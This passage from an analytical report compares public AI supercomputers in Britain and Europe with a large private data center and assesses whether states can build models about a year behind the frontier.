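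In June 2026 the government added another national AI supercomputer to its plans. Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) describes £750 million of new money for it. The price is the same as Edinburgh's, but this appears to be a separate machine because it is planned for 2030.

### How big are these machines?

The comparison is with Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's main data center. Figures in italics are estimates that assume Nvidia's GB200 racks, which provide about 1.36 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The machines that haven't been built yet would have more computing power with newer chips.

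| System | Status in December 2026 | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Running | 5,400 | About 5 MW |
| JUPITER | Running | 24,000 | About 16 MW |
| Edinburgh | Supplier not yet chosen | *33,000* | 24 MW |
| AI Research Resource in 2030 | Planned | *110,000* | *80 MW* |
| One medium EU gigafactory | Bids due in February | *190,000* | *140 MW* |
| One large EU gigafactory | Bids were due on December 3 | *250,000* | *180 MW* |
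| All seven gigafactories | Planned | *1.5 million* | *1.1 GW* |
| Colossus 2 | Running | *1.2–1.4 million* | *0.85–1 GW* |

Colossus 2 has more than 200 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. The seven finished gigafactories together would have only slightly more capacity than Colossus 2, a single company site, has today. At $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $42 billion. Their budget is €30 billion, which DW converts to $34 billion, so it may also be tight.

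The public machines look much larger when compared with a single training run. At 40% utilization, JUPITER could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, and Isambard-AI could do it in about nine. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computation than that to train. But JUPITER couldn't run anything else during that time, including experiments.

### Can a state build last year's model?

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that a determined state can always build last year's model but can't keep pace with the leaders. They wrote the paper in August, two months after a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. They wanted to know whether other countries could protect themselves by building their own models.

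They rely on the earlier point that catching up is getting cheaper while keeping up is getting more expensive, and add that money alone doesn't buy the leaders' know-how. Some of their cost figures come from a consultancy, but most are reasonably sound.

| Figure in the paper | How it compares |
|---|---|
| The cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 | Matches the 2024 study they cite, by Ben Cottier and colleagues |
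| A one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion | Close to Epoch AI's $38 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion | Reasonable for H100s; about $7 billion for newer B200s |
| A single large run will cost over $1 billion by 2027 | Possible, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million at rental prices |
| The computing needed for fixed performance halves every eight months | Probably too slow; Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly fall means a halving in under five |

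The last two rows make catching up look easier than the paper suggests. A simple calculation shows why "last year's model" is about right. If a leader uses *R* times as much training compute as the state, and the leader's effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, the state is behind by:

lag in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *G*

Suppose that each year the leader triples its spending and better algorithms make each unit of computing six times as useful, so that *G* is 18. A state with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about ten months behind. If its budget then stayed flat for a year while the leader's tripled, *R* would rise to 30 and the lag to 14 months. The formula assumes the state knows all the leader's methods, so the real lag would probably be longer.

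Countries can also get last year's model more cheaply by downloading one. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each copy, and Isambard-AI has enough for 85 copies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries store such models and keep the hardware to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They warn that China could withhold future models and that the United States might restrict their use.

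Europe and Britain also remain partly dependent on foreign suppliers when they build computing capacity at home, because they still import their AI chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure a supply.

### What the programs were meant to do

It would be unfair to call these programs failed attempts at AGI, because they have other aims. EuroHPC is meant to give researchers, public bodies and companies, especially small ones, more computing power. The Edinburgh machine will be used to model aircraft, extreme weather and drugs. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Britain doesn't claim in its official documents to seek parity with the frontier. A month on Isambard-AI is useful to a scientist even if Colossus 2 keeps growing.

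The programs are therefore evidence of how well Europe and Britain commit money and deliver projects, but not of how much they could spend in an emergency. The €1 billion of firm EU money is less than 0.01% of the EU's GDP, while Apollo took 0.4% of America's in its peak year. A government that thought its security depended on AGI might find much more money and protect it better. But it would have to find the money every year, and these governments had trouble committing far smaller sums.

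Europe is also making a modest attempt to train a frontier model. In February 2026, the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will fund one project, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The winner may find it harder to get enough time on shared machines than to find a large enough machine.
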